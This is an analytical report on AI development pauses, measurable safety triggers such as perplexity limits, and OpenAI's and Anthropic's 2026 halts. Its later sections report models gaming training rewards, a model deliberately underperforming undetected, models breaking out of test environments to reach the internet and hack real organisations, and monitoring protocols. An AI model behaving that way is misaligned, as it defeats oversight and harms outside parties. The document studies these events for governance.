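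Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities and safety work, and that Amodei doesn't describe anyone checking the 14 days. But he suggests that an outside evaluator could judge where the line falls. The evaluator would need a record of every job that ran on the new model, who started it, and where the results went. Jobs that produce data or code for the next model would deserve the closest inspection.

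Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, which should include job records. thezvi reports that AI companies have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who can see only some of the jobs could easily miss the ones that matter. A company might find it simpler to keep the new model off the computers used for capabilities research, since it is easier to verify that one connection is blocked than to verify the purpose of thousands of jobs.

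### Too short, too powerful, or too lonely

A company that waits while its rivals don't will lose time to them with every generation of models. If a new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 14-day wait sets the company back about two days per generation, which is small against a lead of a few months. The 90-day wait would set it back 15 days each time. If new models doubled the speed of research, the 90-day wait would set it back 45 days, and two generations would use up a three-month lead.

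Google has shown no sign of joining Anthropic. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and its employee Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, according to Freedom Bunker. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* anticipated this problem. It earlier proposed that each company work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but nearly every company believes it has such a competitor.

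A law would bind American companies equally, but not Chinese ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei's September essay compared an international speed limit with the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and said such a limit was at the very edge of what is possible. Inspectors could use satellites to count missile launchers, but they have no comparable way to see whether a model in a foreign data centre is helping with research.

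Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), has suggested a different rule, under which the company with the top-ranked model could not use it to develop frontier AI but everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, but offers the rule to those who do. He argues that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would reduce the leader's advantage, but it would also require the leader to share its strongest model widely, perhaps before anyone had studied it properly.

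Some critics consider even 90 days far too weak. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that Amodei's plan would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically. With a 90-day wait, a company that now needs six months per generation could still double its pace before reaching the ceiling of four a year, and each generation could be a larger jump than the last. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

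Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so judging models one by one would let companies continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. This criticism applies less during a cooling-off period, because nobody has to make that judgment. Once the period ends, though, the company may treat the wait as evidence of safety even if the researchers learned nothing.

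Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the plan gives the government too much power. He complains that Amodei writes pages about how to align AI but nothing about how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep smaller competitors out. His complaint about officials hardly applies to the initial 60 to 90 days, because officials have nothing to decide in that period once a model is covered. It applies much more to the extension, because an agency that could renew the wait without limit could turn a cooling-off period into a ban.

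## Measurable triggers and how they fail

Unlike a cooling-off period, which delays every model it covers, a trigger should delay only the models that need it. Somebody therefore has to tell flawed models from sound ones before release, using whatever measurements exist by then. Measurable triggers are attractive mainly because a company can't easily argue in the week of a launch with a number it agreed to months earlier. But most of the conditions AI companies have published contain no number, and a number doesn't help much if the company can choose how to measure it.

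### The parts of a trigger

Anyone who writes a trigger has to specify seven things: the quantity to measure, the test protocol, who measures it, the threshold, how to treat uncertain results, the consequence, and how the consequence ends. If the text leaves one out, the company decides it later, probably when it is eager to release the model.

One of the few published triggers with a numerical threshold comes from xAI, which makes the Grok models. Its August 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model answered less than 5% of restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The test protocol matters at least as much as the threshold, because a model may refuse nearly all blunt requests and still answer many that skilled attackers have disguised. Whoever picks the questions can therefore move the result above or below 5% without changing the model.

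Suppose the test has 100 questions and the model answers four of them. Its measured rate is 4%, so it passes, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be almost 10%. A stricter rule would require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. To pass, the model could then answer at most one of the 100 questions.

A company whose model fails can retrain it or add a filter before testing again, or it can retest the model unchanged. If each attempt uses 100 new questions, a model with a true rate of 6% has about a 28% chance of passing each time, and a 62% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A good trigger therefore limits retests or pools the results of all attempts.

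Even a precise threshold can be lenient. The same xAI framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to make statements that contradict their beliefs.

### Capability levels

Most companies base their triggers on what a model could help someone do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal trigger as a pair of measurements, one for the level of risk and one for the strength of the protections. If the risk measurement reaches its threshold, the protections must reach theirs, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they do.

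OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity follows this pattern but has no numerical threshold. People at OpenAI had to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, because its perfect score on ExploitBench wasn't enough to determine this. The test covers known flaws in one part of one browser, while the definition of the level concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and tightened its controls before it had a final answer. In effect, it treated an unresolved doubt like a positive result. Such a rule will cause false alarms, but the alternative is to wait for proof that may come only after the release. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began the release. The designation did not forbid this, because OpenAI itself decided whether its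 safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help better-equipped groups make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached CB-2. These judgments are compatible because CB-2 covers only new weapons, but the outcome depends on where experts draw the line between known and new.

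Attaching a number to "significantly" is hard. Researchers could give one group access to the model and another only the internet, then compare how many people in each complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work. If 8 of 20 people succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it, the model may have doubled the success rate, but groups this small often differ that much by chance. A trial with hundreds of participants would give a clearer answer but could take longer than the whole review. It also wouldn't reveal much about expert groups, which are few and expensive to recruit.

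Safeguard tests produce numbers more easily, but these can also mislead. Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% in OpenAI's jailbreak test. If an attacker had ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. A trigger for safeguard performance should therefore specify how many attempts an attacker gets and what happens to an account after several failed attempts.

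### How fast research is speeding up

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which amounts to a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR's investigation inside Anthropic is the best outside evidence on whether the company has reached that threshold, but METR measured something slightly different. METR compared the recent pace of improvement on well-specified tasks with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and did not test whether the faster pace would last.

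The estimates for the same company in the same autumn vary with the method:

| Method | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's capability index, released models only | 1.7 times | Not stated |
| Scores on the same index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's overall estimate | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity with the newest model | About 12 times | Not stated |

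According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the employees' figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 matters more for a trigger. It comes from models Anthropic had built but not released, so anyone measuring only public models would see the acceleration late.

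With a threshold of 2, whether the trigger has fired depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. If the index's best estimate must reach 2, the trigger narrowly stays off. If only the top of the range must reach 2, it has fired, and if the bottom must, it is still some way from firing. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read METR's report together with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

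METR pointed out that the index may overstate the true speed-up because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the pace could still rise as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's redactions make these possibilities hard for outsiders to weigh. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 5 November he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

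This leaves the company in control of both the evidence and the judgment based on it. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem without publishing trade secrets by stating only whether the company had met the condition and how confident the evaluator was. METR's report comes close to this, but nobody had agreed beforehand which estimate to compare with the threshold.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. A trigger based on compute would therefore have missed it. Regulators often use compute because it is easy to count. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But as companies learn to build better models with the same compute, a fixed compute limit lets through increasingly capable models.

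### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a different quantity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers take some text the model has not seen, look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

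log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* gives the equivalent definition with powers of 2. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3 = 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

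OpenAI published its scores for a series of models, and Microsoft added one of its own. The perplexities below are based on the usual assumption of natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | None given |
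| Recent OpenAI models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in hacking and mathematics |
| An OpenAI model tested on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | New mathematical results |
| Next range of concern | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from pretraining, and that later training largely brings out what is already there. Ordinary tests also go out of date. Tests from the time of GPT-3 were of little use by GPT-4, but researchers can measure perplexity the same way for every generation. He is especially worried about AI improving pretraining. OpenAI began to solve open mathematical problems one after another after it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable in 2027. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

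He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody crosses until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to monitoring a model's written chain of thought.

A perplexity limit can take effect earlier than most capability levels. A company can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and stop before the model is finished, and it can often forecast the score from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The company cannot test whether a model can help build a weapon until it has a model to test.

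But perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. The association could also be weaker than his account suggests. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that a fall in perplexity and a jump in mathematical performance may occur together because everything about the models is improving. If the first limit is meant to prevent dangerous surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, it should probably lie some way above 0.70. Stelling and colleagues recommend such safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

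#### Four problems with the score

Different companies' scores are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total prediction loss of 800. Another splits the same text into 1,250 tokens and scores 0.70, for a total of 875. The second model has the better score but predicts the text worse. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by spreading a model's total loss over a common number of tokens, which would change the 0.70 to 0.875. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text instead.

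Companies would also need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI reported scores on its internal code because it relies on those numbers most, but outsiders normally can't repeat the measurement. Microsoft could because OpenAI gave it permission and Microsoft's model uses the same tokens. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and run every company's model on it, though it would have to replace the collection regularly in case some of it leaked into training data. The collection would also need different kinds of text, because a score based only on code would give a company near the limit a reason to train on less code and more of something else, such as biology.

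Perplexity does not capture most progress made after pretraining. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph puts GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have stayed off through nearly all of that progress, so both Pachocki and his critics want to use other measurements alongside it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

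The last problem is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the limit is above zero. If the limit were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 21% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. If the limit were 0.40, those shares would be 14% and 22%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the limit to correspond to large gains in intelligence. If that is right, equally spaced thresholds would allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

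#### The proposals of 30 November

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, takes up the idea and proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and consider it the most promising basis for the thresholds, alongside other evaluations. They want the test at the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor the models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

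This proposal settles little more than the quantity, one of the seven parts of a trigger. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to verify compliance or describe what happens to a company that breaks the agreement. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. Pachocki had asked for outside audits and the involvement of public bodies in another essay, according to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

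The milestone matters as much as the limit and is just as undefined. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's post did not specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would check it. "People can monitor the model" could mean that monitors catch 90% of planted misbehaviour, or 99.9%, or that they catch misbehaviour the model is trying to hide. OpenAI found that Astra could, when pushed, deliberately underperform without being detected, which suggests that a test limited to misbehaviour the model does not try to hide would be too easy.

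Dario Amodei's essay, published a few hours earlier, proposes writing a similar trigger into law. Under his plan, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, no company could train or deploy a model above a set level of capability until safety and security had improved to match. According to Diario TI, he prefers this to a cap on compute and would have a qualified agency such as CAISI choose the thresholds, but proposes no values himself. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure. The main difference is that OpenAI wants companies to agree on the rule, while Amodei wants a law to make it binding.

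An older idea is to limit how fast capability grows instead of how high it gets. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much capability grows each year, and that an international authority could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute. A yearly limit doesn't require anyone to know what level of capability is dangerous, but it depends even more on the scale used to measure capability. For example, a fall of 0.08 in log-perplexity might be modest progress for a year at 0.99 but enormous at 0.76.

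### Most alarms are false when flaws are rare

A trigger can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the time it fires. Suppose 5% of models have a serious flaw, and a trigger fires on 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it fires on 40 of the 50 flawed models and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 review extensions, about 30%, are justified.

One remedy is to use two independent signals and extend the review only if both are positive. Another is to extend if either one is. If each signal is as accurate as the one above, the results are:

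| Rule | Flawed models caught (of 50) | Sound models delayed (of 950) | Share of extensions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both signals | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Either signal | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |

Requiring both signals removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses 36% of the flawed models instead of 20%. With a 30-day extension, the single signal delays sound models by a total of 2,850 days, and the pair delays them by 285. The single signal therefore adds 2,565 days of delay and flags eight more flawed models, which is about 320 days of delay for each extra model flagged. The single signal is better if a missed flaw does more harm than withholding a sound model for 320 days, and if reviewers find the flaw during the extension.

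Real signals are rarely independent. Two tests that consist of requests for help with weapons will probably both miss a flaw that appears only during long tasks with tools. In the worst case, the second test always gives the same result as the first, so requiring both changes nothing. Pairing different kinds of signals, such as a capability test and a report from an outside expert, helps because they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

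A reviewer can also extend the review in stages. Either signal could start a short extension of perhaps a week, during which testers repeat the measurement or try a different one. Only a confirmed result would lead to a long extension. Most sound models would then be delayed a week instead of a month. This only works if testers can run the second measurement within the week.

### Tests that reach their limit

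A threshold is useless if the test can't measure that high. Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the scoring method. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. A 40-hour threshold would trigger a pause under two of the three methods.

Time horizon measurements were already imprecise in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for tasks it completes half the time, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to a lack of data. For tasks the model completes 80% of the time, the horizon was only 27 minutes. A trigger set at "a time horizon of four hours" without a success rate would therefore fire or not depending on which of METR's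 figures someone uses.

Harder tasks are the best remedy, but METR would have to write them, have skilled people complete them for comparison, and check that models can't easily cheat. That takes far longer than a review window, so testers need to build the next test while the current one still works. In the meantime, the trigger can specify that a test no longer counts as evidence of safety once a model nears the maximum score. The developer would then have to treat the model as over the threshold until a better test exists, which gives it a reason to pay for one. If the rule ignored near-maximum scores instead, the developer would benefit from keeping the old tests.

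A low score can mislead, because a model that recognises a test may do badly on purpose. In UK AISI's auditing game, briefly training a model on correct answers exposed one such case. A trigger for dangerous capabilities should therefore require testers to try this kind of training at least once before they accept a low score.

### Conditions nobody can check

The most common failure is a condition too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has met it. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also often wrote that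 they "may consider" major steps such as a pause.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, not how safely they behaved. A company could get credit for clearly defining a useless threshold. The criteria are also deliberately ambitious, and the scoring required judgment, though several researchers reviewed the results and published their reasons. All of them worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42, the Emirati technology company that came third, write its framework. The ranking is therefore less useful than the finding that nearly every framework leaves the important decisions open.

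Companies have reasons to keep their triggers vague. They don't know what their next model will be able to do, and a badly chosen threshold could stop the release of a harmless one. Stelling and colleagues also note that under California's SB-53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise to "consider appropriate measures" rather than to pause at a particular score, which the state could check. A law could remove this incentive by requiring each trigger to include at least a test, a threshold and a consequence.

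Much of the necessary wording already exists. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. These provisions would not help with unfamiliar dangers, because none of the companies described a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk, and a trigger can only respond to a quantity that somebody thought to measure.

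### Consequences a company can rewrite

A company that writes its own trigger can also change what happens when the trigger fires. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34%, the highest score in their study, for the older policy.

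Anthropic had an argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the exception probably applies in nearly all situations. Amodei said in November, according to WPXI, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company makes the same exception, no trigger will stop any of them in a close race, which is when they have the most reason to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

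xAI removed thresholds rather than a consequence. A footnote in the same study recounts that a draft of the company's framework had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them for that reason, but outsiders can't tell, because companies seldom explain such changes.

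Stelling and colleagues would like companies to publish a log of changes with a justification for each. The log would make it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise, but it wouldn't prevent the change. A stronger rule would apply every change only to models whose training starts after the company announces it, so that no one could relax the requirements for a model that had just failed them. A company could still repeal that rule unless it had signed a contract with an outside party or a law fixed the consequence. Amodei's proposal would do this by giving the decision to an agency, though the agency could face political pressure to change the thresholds.

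### Numbers and judgment

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a flawed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because its measurements looked good and it trusted them over its testers' doubts. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

In its May 2025 account of the decision, OpenAI said that the standard tests looked good and that the small group of users who compared the update with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results, and the company sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

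The users' approval was especially poor evidence in this case because people tend to like a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have helped cause the flattery. The measurement and the fault thus both came from what users liked, and testing the update on more users would only have made the result look more certain.

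OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the measurements looked good. The new tests address a known fault. Letting testers' doubts delay a release is more useful against unknown faults, but it needs a procedure too. Testers could record their doubts in writing before they see the other results, so that good scores don't lead them to drop their concerns. Two independent reports of the same problem could then trigger a short extension, during which the company could build the missing test.

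Human judgment produces false alarms and misses like any other signal, and it is easier to influence. A tester who works for the company knows how a delay would hurt the company, and one who distrusts the company may find every model alarming. Numbers offer some protection against both biases. Without them, the most senior person will often win the argument. Numbers can also make it easier to deliver bad news, since telling a chief executive that a model failed an agreed test is easier than saying that it seems wrong.

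Under an "either signal" rule, a measurement over the threshold would automatically extend the review, and nobody could cancel the extension merely because the model seemed fine. A tester's written concern could also extend the review, even if every measurement was favourable. This rule would delay more models that are sound, but extensions based on a concern alone could be short. For the GPT-4o update, even a week might have been enough to write a few hundred conversations in which users were angry or mistaken and count how often the model agreed with them.

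## Halts by AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed work on their models in 2026, usually because something had gone wrong or the company's own staff thought its safeguards were too weak. They hardly ever did so because a model had reached a threshold agreed in advance. Each company decided for itself when to start again, and outsiders could check little of what it did in the meantime.

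### OpenAI's halts

By July, some OpenAI staff were using a model that the company had trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and its persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Limited internal use worked like the first step of a staged release, because the failures appeared while few people had the model.

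After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra's suspected hacking ability as a further reason for slowing down. Many Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August because they did not meet the stricter security rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the more secure systems first.

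OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI was able to find serious weaknesses in eleven days because it was looking for a particular kind of failure and had built a test for it.

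| Date | What stopped | Cause | Prior condition cited | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model for long tasks | Failures in internal use | None | No dates in OpenAI's summary | New tests and alignment work followed |
| July–August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in | None | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring |
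| Until 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Critical level, in part | No start date given | New safety and security requirements |
| From 7 August | Astra jobs without the strictest controls | Astra's hacking ability | Critical level, at first only suspected | Varied by job | Move to more secure systems |
| 20 September–1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model's unauthorised internet access | None | 11 days | Break-out tests and repairs |
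| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | An internal "bar" | Open-ended | No release in KTVU's account of 30 November |

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's first halt came in February, when it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards during reinforcement learning. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits.

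By spring, Anthropic was producing *training environments* faster than it could check them. An environment is a practice task for a model, together with the task's tools and grading system. Anthropic had also accidentally trained some models on their own chains of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, it froze all changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and put those back only after repairs. This freeze was much narrower than a halt to all training.

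In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also temporarily stopped working on pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic thought its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

After Anthropic found in July that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also stopped training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), UK AISI had meanwhile documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its own hacking tests, most by Mythos 5 and two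 involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last three halts in the table come from Amodei's essay of 30 November.

| Date | What stopped | Cause | Prior condition cited | Length | What ended it, or should end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview | Gaming of rewards | None | Three days of training discarded | Restart from an earlier checkpoint |
| February–June | General release of Mythos | Danger to the public, in Anthropic's view | None in Tech Trenches' account | About four months | Release in June |
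| April | Changes to training environments | Faulty environments | None | About a month | Repairs and new certification |
| From April | Most new product features | Growing security risk | None | Until early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team |
| July–August | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Break-ins during tests | None | Over by 31 August | New safeguards and rules for testers |
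| July–August | Higher-risk training environments | Break-ins during tests | None | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier or review by hand |
| Announced 30 November | Full internal use of one model | Unfinished tests and controls | None | No dates given | More tests and stronger monitoring |
| Announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | An internal standard | Open-ended | Better classifiers |
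| November–January | Pretraining of the next model | Security and alignment below a new standard | An internal standard | At least six weeks | Anthropic's judgement in January |

Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models. A misconfiguration in a test that Irregular ran let Meta's Muse model reach the internet and hack another company. KTVU lists both companies' incidents and mentions no halt at either, but either company could have stopped work without announcing it.

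### Incidents and thresholds

Six of the 15 halts in the two tables followed an incident or a failure in internal use. A published threshold played a part in two halts, both involving OpenAI's Critical level. One of these followed the Hugging Face break-in and is also counted among the six. In the other eight, the company acted on faults in training, worrying behaviour or doubts about its defences.

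The count depends on how one divides the announcements, and the cases aren't independent. Four of the six halts after incidents go back to the same few weeks in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Thresholds would play a small role even under a different count.

A halt after an incident comes too late for the first victim. It can prevent a repeat, but only if the company understands what went wrong and fixes it. The Astra case was better because OpenAI tightened its controls over a suspected ability before Astra had done any known damage. But OpenAI acted after a break-in by other models, so it is hard to know how strictly it would have applied the Critical level without that incident.

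Some of the other halts may be more useful examples than either kind. Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview because somebody noticed odd comments in its code, not because a score had crossed a threshold. Fixing the fault at that point meant losing three days of training. If the company had found it after release, it would have had to retrain the model or suppress the behaviour while people were using it.

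Incidents could serve as triggers. For example, a company could promise to stop all training with internet tools if a model enters an outside system without permission. This rule would be much easier to apply than a threshold for "significant" help with weapons, since the main question is whether the model got in. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited such a rule when it announced its halts in August.

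OpenAI's new monitoring system has something close to a trigger with a review period, on a small scale. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

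The activity therefore stays on hold by default, even if the investigation is slow, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. But this rule applies to a single activity, and OpenAI has described no equivalent under which several such alarms would automatically stop a whole training run or delay a release.

### Conditions for restarting

On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted to study smaller runs, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding. It named the kinds of protection it was adding, such as stronger isolation from the internet, but did not specify a test result that the model had to achieve. Ten days later, it restarted the run because the new requirements were in place.

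Twenty-three days after that, OpenAI paused training again over the model that had gained internet access. The August requirements had satisfied the company but had not removed the danger of another escape. The monitoring added during the August halt may still have helped OpenAI contain the September incident. But the second pause suggests that a restart should depend on attempts to break the new protections, as it did in October, and not only on installing them.

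Anthropic published its clearest conditions for outside hacking tests. By default, testers must run the model in an isolated environment without internet access, check the settings before every evaluation, and have a monitor that can end the exercise. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task may look for targets elsewhere. In the prompt, testers should tell the model not to access the internet rather than just say it has no access, since that may be wrong.

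An outsider could check most of these conditions one by one. The exit criteria for the teams that Anthropic reassigned in April may have been just as precise, but the company describes them only as "strict" in its account. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer, but that is hard to interpret without knowing what the criteria were.

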